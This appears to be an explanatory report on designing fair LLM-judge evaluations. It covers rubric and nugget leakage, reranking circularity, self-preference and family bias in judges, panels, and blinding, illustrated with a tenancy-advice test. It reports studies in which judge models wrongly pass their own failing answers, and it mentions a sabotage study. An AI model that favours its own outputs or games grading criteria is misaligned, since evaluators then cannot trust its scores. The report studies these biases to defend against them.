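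The score was *normalized discounted cumulative gain* (NDCG), which gives more credit for relevant documents near the top of a ranking. In a common version, each document's grade is divided by a number that grows with its position:

DCG = the sum of grade / log₂(position + 1)

NDCG = DCG of the ranking / DCG of the best possible ranking

Reranking can improve a system and mislead its evaluators at the same time. In an invented example, a system returns four documents in the order W, X, Y, Z, and people and a model grade them from 0 to 3.

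| Document | People's grade | Model's grade |
|---|---|---|
| W | 0 | 0 |
| X | 3 | 1 |
| Y | 2 | 3 |
| Z | 1 | 2 |

Sorting by the model's grades gives Y, Z, X, W, while sorting by people's grades gives X, Y, Z, W. The three rankings get these scores:

| Ranking | NDCG with people's grades | NDCG with the model's grades |
|---|---|---|
| Original: W, X, Y, Z | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Sorted by the model: Y, Z, X, W | 0.87 | 1.00 |
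| Sorted by people: X, Y, Z, W | 1.00 | 0.82 |

The model correctly moves the useless document W to the bottom, so people also prefer the new order to the original. But the model underrates X, and scoring with its own labels can't detect that mistake. Under those labels, the reranked system gets a perfect score and beats the ranking that people consider ideal.

The real experiment had a similar outcome. According to people's labels, reranking improved the systems, so developers have good reason to use it. But UMBRELA became less accurate at ranking the systems. The table uses Kendall's tau, which is the share of system pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

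| | Original systems | Reranked systems |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs on which UMBRELA and people disagreed | 8% | 18% |
| Kendall's tau | 0.84 | 0.63 |

Sixty systems form 1,770 pairs, so the number of disagreements rose from roughly 140 to 320. Among the top 20 reranked systems, tau was only 0.44. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 with UMBRELA's labels, which suggests there was almost nothing left to improve, but the same systems scored only 0.68 to 0.72 with people's labels.

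The inflated scores are clear evidence of circularity. The extra disagreement is harder to interpret, because reranking every system with the same grades also makes the systems more alike, and so harder for any evaluator to order. Reranking with one model's grades and scoring with an unrelated model's would help separate the effect of circularity from the effect of similarity.

Circularity may already have affected one entry in the original competition. The system used a model-based evaluator internally, and it scored 0.81 with UMBRELA's labels but 0.63 with human labels.

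### When a system can predict the grading criteria

Evaluators often grade longer answers with *nuggets*, facts that a good answer should contain. *Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a system could gain by knowing the nuggets in advance. Their system, Crucible, drafts its own list of nuggets for a request, finds sentences that cover them and assembles a report with citations. An automatic judge then checks the report against the official nuggets.

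The test had 19 report requests. For each one, people read the documents and wrote 10 to 20 question-and-answer nuggets without help from a model. When the researchers gave Crucible these nuggets in place of its own, its reports covered 44–59% more of them. When Crucible could also filter its sentences with the judge's prompts, it scored 0.97 to 0.99 out of 1 on all four measures, including the share of citations that support their sentences.

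This is an extreme case, because a real system wouldn't guess every nugget, but Crucible did guess some without help. For a report on lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup, it came up with a question that was also on the official list, about how much a court had ordered the manufacturer to pay one man.

If the target model wrote the nuggets, it would be closer to the extreme case. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric research, reports that rubrics by the same model are consistent with each other but differ from other models' rubrics. Even if the team hid A's rubric from it, A would probably still cover many of the same points in its replies.

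It is less clear how much of Crucible's gain was real. Nugget scores are supposed to reward reports for covering more of the facts readers need, which does make a report better. The researchers don't believe the near-perfect scores reflect a real achievement, but when they compared two of the reports themselves, for only one request, they disagreed about which had more relevant facts.

### Nuggets from a different model family

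The nuggets in that experiment came from people. *DoGMaTiQ* tests whether a model can write them without favouring systems built on the same model. A model summarises each source document and writes questions and answers from the summary. The method then merges duplicates and keeps the 20 best questions for each topic.

The researchers scored 59 systems from a 2025 TREC track twice, once with nuggets written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and once with nuggets written by a Llama model. The ten systems that used Crucible with Llama scored much too high with Llama's nuggets but didn't stand out with Claude's. Both models had written their nuggets from the documents, so grounding alone hadn't prevented the problem.

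The table shows how well the resulting rankings agreed, by Kendall's tau, with two rankings based on human work. People wrote the nuggets for both, but an automatic judge looked for them in the reports for one ranking and people did so for the other.

| Writer of the nuggets | People's nuggets, automatic judge | People's nuggets, people as judges |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.734 | 0.505 |
| Llama | 0.319 | 0.505 |
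| People | – | 0.578 |

Claude's advantage is large in the middle column and disappears in the last one, although a version of tau that gives more weight to the top systems still favoured Claude there, by 0.383 to 0.287. The researchers also found Llama's nuggets less tailored to the person requesting the report, so Claude may simply write better ones. They expect Claude's nuggets would inflate Crucible's scores if Crucible ran on Claude, but they didn't test this.

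### How judges use references

The effect of grading material also depends on how much the judge relies on it. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) removed parts of the rubrics for 12 questions from Taiwanese national exams and had six model configurations grade the same answers again. In this study, reliability is the share of score variation that comes from differences between answers rather than between judges.

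| What the judge saw | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Official answer and detailed criteria | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

The official answer accounted for nearly all of the effect. If this also holds for other tests, replacing A's criteria but keeping its reference answers would leave most of the problem. Detailed criteria may matter more for tenancy advice, though, because it is less standardised than an exam answer.

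When judges had the exam boards' material, Lin found no sign that they preferred answers from their own model family. This may not hold for more subjective criteria, since *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that judges still overrate their own answers when they use rubrics to grade responses to health questions.

Even a correct reference can mislead a judge. In *Curse of Knowledge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a model write reference answers and rubrics for 1,056 pairs of answers, each made up of a better and a worse one. Another model then altered the worse answer to resemble the reference while trying to keep the answer's original meaning. The table shows how often three of the six judges scored the pairs correctly.

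| Judge | Original pairs, no reference | Original pairs, with reference | Altered pairs, no reference | Altered pairs, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.5% | 70.6% | 56.7% | 56.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.2% | 74.0% | 59.7% | 58.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.3% | 72.9% | 64.3% | 59.8% |

References raised all six judges' accuracy on the original pairs and lowered it on the altered pairs. Most of the drops were small, and the alterations lowered accuracy much more than the references did. Rubrics had a similar but generally weaker effect.

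The researchers found larger effects on olympiad mathematics, where the references were official solutions. They measured how often a judge that had correctly located an error in an answer failed to locate it a second time. For the reasoning model QwQ-32B, this happened 11% of the time with unaltered answers and 47% of the time after the researchers made the answer's approach more like the official one.

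This matters when A writes the reference answers, because A's replies would resemble them without anyone altering the replies. But the experiment didn't test that situation, and a natural resemblance may mislead judges less than a deliberate one.

*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced correct reference answers with incorrect ones. The judges often ignored the reference and relied on information from their training, even with prompts designed to prevent this, and their grading became much less reliable. If A's reference answers contain legal errors, an independent judge might ignore some and apply others when grading, so the team can't rely on the judge to correct them.

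### Direct tests of self-written grading material

The closest direct test involves reference answers and comes from *Khmer PFGen-Bench* (Loem, Imajo and colleagues, 2026), which has 50 questions in Khmer, the main language of Cambodia. Nine models from different families wrote 18,274 reference answers. A program scores each reply by comparing its short character sequences with those in the references and by checking for required keywords. There is no judge whose self-preference could affect the scores.

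When the researchers included a model's own references, its score rose by up to 0.04, and eight of the 19 tested models changed rank. In another experiment, they used references from four model families, then replaced one family's references with those of a fifth. The model that had written the replaced references lost about 0.03 to 0.05, but its score changed by less than 0.01 when they replaced another family's references instead. Other models in its family also lost some of their advantage, even though they had written none of the references.

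These effects are small, and the overall ranking hardly changed. Even rankings based on 40 references per question from a single family correlated at 0.96 to 0.99 with the ranking based on all the references. But a gain of 0.04 can change the order of two models with close scores. The published leaderboard therefore leaves out a model's own references when scoring it, but keeps those from other models in its family.

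There is very little direct evidence on whether a model scores higher under a rubric it wrote. To test this properly, two models would each write a rubric, and an unrelated judge would grade both models' answers with both rubrics. No published experiment appears to have done this. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) compares rubrics from different writers but measures the judge's accuracy. As the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people's preferences 79.2% of the time with its own rubrics, 78.3% with GPT-5's and 75.9% with none. These results don't show whether Gemini's own answers would score higher under Gemini's rubrics.

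There is better evidence that the writer of a rubric affects the scores. *RubricRAG* (2026) reports correlations of only 0.331 to 0.545 between scores from model-written and human-written rubrics. In *RubricBench* (2026), the best judges using their own rubrics were accurate 50-something percent of the time, in the high 50s, while the best result with human-written rubrics was about 85%. The gap was widest on safety questions, where accuracy was 25–30% with the judges' own rubrics and over 90% with human-written ones.

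*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* says that model-written rubrics emphasise format and length and overlook unstated requirements, such as whether a task is feasible. It cites a case in which GPT-4o's accuracy was 55.6% without a rubric and 42.9% with simple model-written rubrics.

These results don't prove that A would gain from writing its own rubric, because a poor rubric could hurt the model that wrote it as much as any other. They are still a good reason to have a different writer prepare the rubric.

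### Writing and checking the grading material

The tenancy team should ask a housing lawyer to write the criteria and any reference answers from the law and the case file, before anyone collects replies. Someone who has already read A's replies may treat whatever A mentioned as the standard. The criteria should also be specific enough that A can't meet them with generic advice. For example, a reply could earn points for warning about a risk documented in the file, but none for a general suggestion to see a lawyer.

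Experts may find it difficult to list every criterion in advance. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) describes a tool that shows experts anonymous answers in random order and lets them highlight or note what matters. A model then turns each note into a clearly worded question and looks for where the answers address it, but it can't propose criteria of its own. The tool is a prototype, and the paper doesn't measure whether it reduces bias. The team could use the same approach with replies from models that aren't in the test, so the lawyer has examples without seeing A's or B's answers.

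If an expert can't write all the material, the team can use a model from outside A's and B's families and lineages. It should work from the file and the relevant law, and cite a page or legal provision for each criterion.

Asking a person to approve the model's list is a weak check. Dietz warns that people who see a model's decision before forming their own tend to agree with it, even when it is wrong. The lawyer should write criteria for perhaps five of the twenty questions without seeing the model's list, then compare the two. If the model missed something essential on several of the five, the lawyer should write the criteria for the remaining questions too. For relevance labels, people can judge a random sample of documents before they see the model's labels. If people review the model's labels, the team can plant some wrong ones to see whether the reviewers notice, as Dietz and colleagues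 suggest.

The team should keep the finished criteria out of A's instructions and out of any files A's tools can open. The person who writes the case summary shouldn't see the criteria either, because the summary might then favour the facts that earn points.

The team can also ask A to write a rubric in a new conversation, then check how many of the lawyer's criteria it includes. Some overlap is fine, since any competent adviser would mention the obvious points. If A lists nearly all of the lawyer's criteria, the team should ask the lawyer whether they leave out anything that depends on the details of this case.

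Graders will find some criteria ambiguous. The lawyer can reword them without knowing which replies would benefit, and the team should then use the new wording to regrade every reply from both models and both conditions.

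## Choosing the judge

The lawyer's rubric still needs a judge, and the team originally planned to use A. Even a specific criterion, such as "warns that withholding rent could lead to eviction", can require judgement. If a reply says only that withholding rent "carries risks", the judge has to decide whether that counts. A would gain an unfair advantage if it accepted the vague wording in its own replies but rejected it in B's.

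### Why a judge may favour its own answers

The best-known explanation for self-preference is that judges recognise their own text. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had models compare their own news summaries with others. On two sets of articles, GPT-4 scored 0.67 and 0.75 for recognising its own summaries and 0.71 and 0.91 for preferring them, where 0.5 means no recognition or no preference. A small Llama 2 model scored close to 0.5 throughout. When models were trained to recognise their own text, those that became better at it also showed stronger self-preference.

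A judge could also favour its own text without recognising it. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that judges rated text more highly than people did when it was predictable to the judge, whether or not the judge had written it. A model's own text is usually predictable to it, and so is much of the text from related models.

Shared errors are another cause, since a judge may accept a mistake that it would make itself. Sometimes, though, the judge prefers its own answer because that answer is better, which isn't bias.

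### Self-preference on pass-or-fail criteria

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, by Pombal, Rei and Martins, tests whether clear criteria prevent this bias. Twelve models from five families answered the same tasks and then judged all twelve models' answers, one criterion at a time. The tasks came from IFEval (simple instructions such as avoiding commas), LiveCodeBench (computer code) and HealthBench (medical conversations with criteria written by people). Programs can check every criterion in the first two, so the researchers knew which verdicts on those tasks were wrong.

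They looked only at criteria that an answer really failed, and calculated how often the judge marked them as met. This is the judge's false-pass rate. Their measure of self-preference is:

self-preference ratio = false-pass rate for the judge's own answers / average false-pass rate for unrelated models' answers

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and a ratio of 2 means the judge wrongly passes its own failures twice as often. The table shows the largest judge from each family, plus GPT-5.

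| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |

On LiveCodeBench, eight of the twelve judges had ratios clearly above 1. On IFEval, eleven were above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47, for example, is based on only 7 false passes among 32 failures.

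GPT-5's ratio of 20 on LiveCodeBench is surprising because its verdicts there were 97% accurate. The underlying numbers explain how both can be true:

| | GPT-5's code | Unrelated models' code |
|---|---|---|
| Failed tests | 337 | 17,722 |
| Failed tests that GPT-5 marked as passed | 128 | 252 |
| False-pass rate | 38.0% | 1.9% (average per model) |

GPT-5 rarely wrote failing code, so its 128 false passes for itself are only about 0.2% of all its verdicts. The ratio of 20 is high because GPT-5 almost never passed other models' failing code. Each model's code faced roughly 5,700 tests, so the false passes add a little over two percentage points to GPT-5's own score. A false-pass rate of 1.9% would add about 0.3 points to the score of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which failed 853 tests. A two-point advantage can change a ranking, but it is much smaller than the ratio suggests.

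A judge with a low ratio can still be a poor choice. Gemma 3 12B had a ratio of 0.97 on LiveCodeBench because it marked about 60% of failed tests as passed, whoever had written the code.

Some of GPT-5's ratio may come from the quality of its code, since a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues used only tests that both GPT-5 and one other strong model had failed, the ratio fell to 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.3 against Qwen3 235B. These figures are probably more uncertain than the reported margins suggest, because the margins were calculated as if every test were independent. Each programming problem had about 32 tests, so misreading one program could produce dozens of false passes.

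HealthBench has no program to check whether responses meet its criteria, so the researchers used the majority vote of five large judges, one from each family, as the reference. They compared each judge's scores with the reference scores, after subtracting the judge's general leniency. On a 100-point scale, GPT-5 overrated itself by 4.6 points, while Gemma 3 4B overrated itself by 10.9 and underrated GPT-5 by 12.5. GPT-5 led Gemma 3 4B by 23.5 points in the reference scores, but the two would have been almost level with Gemma as the judge.

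Few evaluators would choose such a small model as a judge, so GPT-5's 4.6 points are the more useful warning. The two Claude judges also scored GPT-5 above the reference, by 1.0 and 1.9 points, so the reference may have been too harsh on GPT-5, and the 4.6 figure is approximate.

Self-preference on HealthBench was stronger for criteria about emergency referrals, where the odds of a judge wrongly favouring an answer rose about twice as much if the answer was its own. The tenancy rubric's criteria about sending the tenant to a lawyer are a close equivalent.

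On IFEval, self-preference was much stronger when judges compared two answers side by side than when they marked each answer separately. The tenancy team should therefore keep scoring each reply separately, although these tests didn't include GPT-5 or the Claude models.

Pombal and colleagues also tested two of the proposed causes on the nine open-weight judges. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for answers that a judge identified as its own and 0.72 for those it didn't, which fits the recognition explanation. Predictability explained less, as the ratio was still 1.48 among the quarter of answers that were most predictable to each judge. Neither result proves a cause, since the answers that a judge recognises may also differ in length or difficulty.

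### Bias, better answers or uncertainty

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) asked how often self-preference is justified. Eleven judges from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The questions covered mathematics (MATH500), general knowledge (MMLU) and programming (MBPP+), and all had answers that a program could check.

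Models that were better at a task were also better at judging it, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90. Much of the strong models' self-preference was correct. On MATH500, when Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer and only one of the two answers was right, its own was right 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still preferred its own 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% of the time on MMLU.

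The 97% and the 86% don't conflict. Suppose a judge compares its own answer with another in 100 pairs where only one answer is right, and its own is right in 95 of them. If it always picks its own answer, 95% of its votes are correct, but it is wrong in all five cases where the other answer is right. A high share of justified votes may therefore show only that the judge is good at the task. The five cases where its own answer is wrong test whether it can judge its own work.

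Even such cases don't prove favouritism, because the judge may simply not know the right answer. To test this, Roytburg and colleagues replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and asked the judge to vote again:

self-preference effect = probability of voting for its own wrong answer − probability of voting for the other model's wrong answer

Suppose a judge gives its own wrong answer a 50% chance of winning and another model's wrong answer a 45% chance. Only the five-point difference can be due to authorship.

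They applied this test to data and methods from four earlier studies, including those of Chen and colleagues and of Panickssery and colleagues. Excluding news summaries, they tested 50 combinations of judge and dataset. On average, judges gave their own wrong answers about a 39% chance of winning, and the self-preference effect was only about 5 points. The average reduction in self-preference across the 50 combinations was 89.6%. The results table shows that roughly this share of the self-preference disappeared under the test, although the abstract is worded as if it had remained.

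GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 showed negative self-preference on news summaries, meaning they were more likely to vote for another model's inferior summary than for their own. This weakens the original evidence for self-preference, though some of the replacement summaries came from much newer models and may have been better than GPT-4's.

A substantial effect remained for some judges. Including the summaries, 28 of the 54 results were still statistically significant. On MMLU, the effect was 23 points for Llama 3.3 70B and 19 points for Qwen2.5-72B. Larger models again tended to show a larger effect, so Chen and colleagues' concern about strong judges still applies, though the effects were smaller.

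The remaining effect may have causes other than recognition. The replacement answer is also wrong, but it may contain a different mistake. Roytburg and colleagues got consistent but less precise results when they used only replacements with the same wrong answer. On open-ended tasks, they had to rely on other models to decide which answer was worse. For some of these tasks, they reused data from *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), in which GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 had made that judgment. Those models can have biases of their own.

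Results also differ on whether reasoning reduces self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that judges favoured their own wrong answers less when they reasoned before giving a verdict. Roytburg and colleagues got mixed results, and for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, self-preference rose from 9 to 19 points with step-by-step reasoning. Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on IFEval from 84% to 92% without reducing its self-preference ratio. Reasoning can make a judge more accurate, but the team shouldn't expect it to make A judge its own outputs fairly.

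### Why uncertainty can still distort a ranking

Even if all self-preference came from uncertainty, model A would be a poor judge of a comparison between itself and model B. Suppose each model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and they fail on different questions. As judge, A accepts every correct answer, 40% of wrong answers to questions it can't answer itself, and 10% of wrong answers to the rest, regardless of which model wrote them.

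| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80 | 80 |
| Wrong answers that A accepts | 8 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Score | 88 | 82 |

Roytburg and colleagues' test would find no self-preference here, because A treats any two wrong answers to the same question alike. Yet A still scores six points higher than an equally good model, because it is least reliable as a judge on the questions it answered wrongly.

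### Judges from the same family

Using A-mini or another relative of A as the judge doesn't solve the problem. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of open-weight models on 194 prompts. A judge from each family compared the answers from every pair of families in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts. Each judge assessed answers from a relative and from unrelated models, but never its own.

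The table shows the average share of the vote that each family's answers received.

| Family that wrote the answers | From its own family's judge | From the other families' judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |

The researchers calculated the differences before rounding. Each difference compares different judges on the same family's answers, because comparing one judge's support for different families is misleading. That comparison would miss the Yi judge's apparent preference for its own family. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers about half the vote, roughly what it gave the others, while the other judges gave Yi only 42.1%. The comparison would also overstate the Qwen judge's bias, because much of the gap between its support for Qwen and its support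 for other families reflects the quality of Qwen's answers.

The family effect didn't shrink after taking into account answer quality, measured independently by the verdicts two people agreed on for a sample of the pairs. Predictability seemed to matter more here than in Pombal and colleagues' study. On average, judges assigned each word or word fragment about twice the probability in a related model's answers as in other answers. Accounting for this difference cut the estimated family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues don't treat this as proof that predictability causes the preference, since better answers might also be more predictable.

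The team should also check the lineage entries in its table, since preference leakage can occur between models from different companies.

### What a panel can and can't fix

Evaluators often use several judges and take a majority vote or an average. Pombal and colleagues formed a panel from the largest or strongest judge in each of the five families. On LiveCodeBench, the self-preference ratio for GPT-5's code fell from 20.15 with GPT-5 as the only judge to 4.18 with the panel. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it fell from 1.78 to 1.29. The reductions on IFEval were small and not statistically significant.

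Self-preference probably doesn't explain all of the 4.18. GPT-5 had only one of the five votes, so a failed test could pass only if at least two unrelated judges made the same mistake. GPT-5's failures may be hard for any judge to spot. On criteria that every model had failed, the panel's members agreed on wrong verdicts more often than expected by chance.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much such shared errors reduce the value of a panel. Nine judges from seven families decided, for example, whether one sentence follows from another. The reference was the majority answer of 100 people for each question. If *k* is the number of judges and *r* the average correlation between their errors, the number of independent votes that the panel is worth is:

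effective votes = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*]

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 count as about 2.2 independent votes (9 / 4.13). The panel also did little or no better than its best member.

| Set of questions | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |

Choosing judges from different model families didn't make their errors independent. The three pairs with the most similar errors each combined judges from two different companies, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even when all nine judges agreed on an MNLI question, they were wrong 9% of the time.

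These were classification questions, many of them ambiguous enough for people to disagree about, so the figures may not apply to tenancy advice. They also measure only accuracy. A panel that is no more accurate than its best member can still reduce self-preference, because it dilutes the vote of any judge that favours its own answers. But using a single good judge unrelated to the tested models avoids that biased vote altogether.

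If the team uses a panel, it should leave out judges related to a tested model instead of relying on the others to outvote them. Pombal and colleagues' HealthBench results show how a related judge's vote can hide bias. GPT-oss-120B's ratio was 1.00 when the reference included its own vote, and it rose to 1.26 when its family's vote was removed. In Awuni and colleagues' study, panels with one judge related to one of the two candidates reached a different result from the balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons. Some of those changes would have happened anyway, since removing one family from the balanced panel changed 2–13% of the results.

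Leaving out only the judges related to each tested model also means that different models are scored by different panels, some stricter than others. Suppose the panel has judges from families A, B and C, which would give the same set of answers average scores of 6, 7 and 8. Without judge A, model A averages 7.5, while model C, without judge C, averages 6.5 for equally good answers. The simplest solution is to remove every judge related to any tested model, so that the same panel scores every model. If that leaves too few judges, the team can have all the original judges score a common set of answers by models outside the test, and use the results to adjust for strictness.

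### A weaker independent judge or a stronger related one

The best judge available may be related to A. Whether the team should use it depends on both how many errors it makes and how those errors are distributed.

Let *t* be the share of criteria that a model's replies really meet. Let *s* be the share of those that the judge passes, and *f* its false-pass rate on the rest. The model's expected score is:

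score = *s* × *t* + *f* × (1 − *t*)

Suppose model A actually meets 70 of 100 criteria and model B meets 75. The stronger judge is related to A. It passes 95% of the criteria that each model meets, but it also wrongly passes 35% of the criteria A fails and 5% of the criteria B fails. The weaker judge is unrelated to both models and is right 85% of the time for each, whether or not the criterion is met.

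| | A | B | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria really met | 70 | 75 | 5 |
| Score from the stronger, related judge | 77 | 72.5 | −4.5 |
| Score from the weaker, unrelated judge | 64 | 67.5 | 3.5 |

The related judge is more accurate overall, at about 91%, but it ranks the models in the wrong order. The unrelated judge gets both scores wrong and understates B's lead, but it still ranks B first.

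The weaker judge requires more criteria. With only 100, chance could easily reverse a lead of 3.5 points. The team would need roughly 2,000 to be reasonably sure of the lead, even if every verdict were independent. With the related judge, more criteria would only make the wrong order look more certain.

The related judge could be the better choice if its bias were smaller. In this example, it would rank B first as long as it wrongly passed fewer than 20% of A's failures. At 8%, A would score 68.9 and B 72.5, so B's lead would be 3.6 points, about the same as with the weaker judge. The team can tolerate more bias when B's real lead is larger.

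A judge unrelated to the tested models also has to be good enough to give useful verdicts. Awuni and colleagues found that their Gemma judge changed its choice on 79% of pairs when the two answers swapped places.

### Choosing a judge for the tenancy test

Programs should check whatever they can. A program can test whether a reply gives the notice period recorded in the answer key, or whether a document cited in the reply exists in the file. The program won't favour A's wording, but whoever writes it must allow for different ways of writing the same answer.

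For the other criteria, the team can shortlist judges from outside A's and B's families and lineages. A housing lawyer marks perhaps 200 replies by models that aren't in the test, and each candidate judge marks the same replies. The team should check the false-pass rate as well as overall accuracy, because a judge can be accurate overall and still miss most of the failures. As Chen and colleagues recommend, the team should also test how well each candidate can do the task, for example by giving it the 100 questions on tenancy law.

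One good judge may be enough, but a second from another unrelated family can reveal replies that need a closer look. Pombal and colleagues found that removing criteria on which judges often disagreed reduced self-preference. But those criteria may matter most to the tenant, so the team shouldn't just drop them. It can send them to the lawyer instead. If no unrelated judge is good enough, statistical methods such as the one in *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) can reduce a related judge's family bias after grading.

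People should grade at least some replies for caution itself, because models may share a mistaken idea of what caution looks like. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared model judges with human raters on the same samples of behaviour. The model judges' ratings tended to match what the tested models reported about themselves, but the human ratings didn't. The model judges also relied much more on length when rating verbosity. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with length, compared with 0.44 for people. Adding model judges to a panel wouldn't correct a bias they all share.

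Human graders also make mistakes. Awuni and colleagues recruited three graduate-level researchers and had to exclude one whose ratings seemed careless. The other two agreed on only two-thirds of the pairs. But Kohli estimates that panels of people are worth four to six independent votes, about twice as many as the panel of nine models. If the team can afford only a few hours of lawyers' time, it should have two lawyers mark the same small sample to learn how much disagreement to expect before attributing any to the judge's errors.

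## Blinding the grader

The tenancy team now has an unrelated judge, and two housing lawyers will mark a sample of the replies. Information about how a reply was produced could still bias any of their scores. A lawyer who expects long files to make A cautious may count "you might want to get advice" as a warning if the reply followed the long file and as padding if it didn't. *Blinding* means keeping such information from graders so that it can't affect their scores.

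Medical researchers have measured how much blinding matters. In a clinical trial, a blinded assessor decides whether a patient has improved without knowing which treatment the patient received. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a 2016 systematic review, compared trials with and without blinded assessors. For yes-or-no outcomes that depended on the assessor's judgement, treatments looked better when assessors weren't blinded, with a ratio of odds ratios of 0.64. An odds ratio below 1 means treated patients had lower odds of a bad outcome. If blinded assessors found 0.80, unblinded ones would typically have found about 0.51.

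That figure comes from a single study, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.43 to 0.96. Four other studies that mixed subjective and objective outcomes together showed no effect of blinding the assessor (a ratio of 1.01). *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) also describes the wider evidence on blinding as inconsistent. The tenancy team therefore has most to gain from blinding when it scores caution, and little when it checks whether a reply gives the right notice period.

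Whoever runs the evaluation should arrange the blinding before anyone grades, because no analysis can reliably remove the bias from unblinded grading afterwards, according to *Blinding in Clinical Trials*. An outside grader makes blinding easier. *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* covers 125 trials that didn't fully conceal the treatments. Only 26% of them reported blinded assessment, compared with 71% of those with an independent assessor.

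### What to hide

The team needs to hide four things, and hiding one of them doesn't hide the others.

| What to hide | How it could leak in the tenancy test |
|---|---|
| Author | A model name in the file name or in the reply itself |
| Test condition | A column headed "long file", or a reply that cites a letter from the file |
| Hypothesis | Grading instructions that mention the expected result |
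| Conversation | The summary, earlier turns, or the judge's notes on other replies |

When the team compares A with B, it matters that the grader doesn't know which model wrote each reply, but when the team compares A's replies with and without the long file, it matters more that the grader doesn't know which replies were written with the file.

In the UK AI Security Institute's sabotage study, Sonnet 4.5 acted as a simulator, and the instruction to look for misalignment led it to make some harmless tasks more provocative. This is the closest evidence on how knowing the hypothesis might affect a judge. A judge that knows the team expects more caution after long files might look harder for caution in those replies. The grading instructions should define caution without saying why the team is measuring it.

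*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models can rate text more leniently when it appears in their own earlier turn, so the grader should work in a fresh session.

### A large test with the names hidden

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well hiding the author of each answer protects a medical evaluation from bias. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 clinical questions that practising US doctors had submitted to the OpenEvidence platform. Each model then judged all eight answers to a question at once, without names and in random order. It scored them from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness, then ranked them from 1 (best) to 8.

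Their main measure compares how different judges rank the same answer:

Answer Rank Bias = average rank from the seven outside judges − rank from the model's own judge

If the outside judges rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the bias is +2. Answer quality alone doesn't raise the figure, because all the judges rank the same text. The bias reaches its maximum of 7 when every outside judge ranks the answer last and the model that wrote it ranks it first.

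The average bias was +1.22 places, and all eight judges favoured their own answers. Ansari and colleagues also report the share of rival answers that each judge ranked below its own, and the two middle columns of the table follow from that share.

| Judge | Average rank it gave its own answers | Average rank from outside judges | Answer Rank Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 |
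| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 |

GPT-5.6 Sol usually ranked its own answers first or second, while the other judges placed them between fourth and fifth. Claude Opus 5 raised its own answers by much less, but the other judges already ranked them second on average. It could raise them by only about one place, and it raised them by nearly that much. The table therefore doesn't show that Opus 5 would be a fairer judge than Sol if its own answers were weaker.

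Raw scores can hide a grader's bias toward its own answers. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the outside judges did, yet it ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers, presumably because it graded the others even more strictly.

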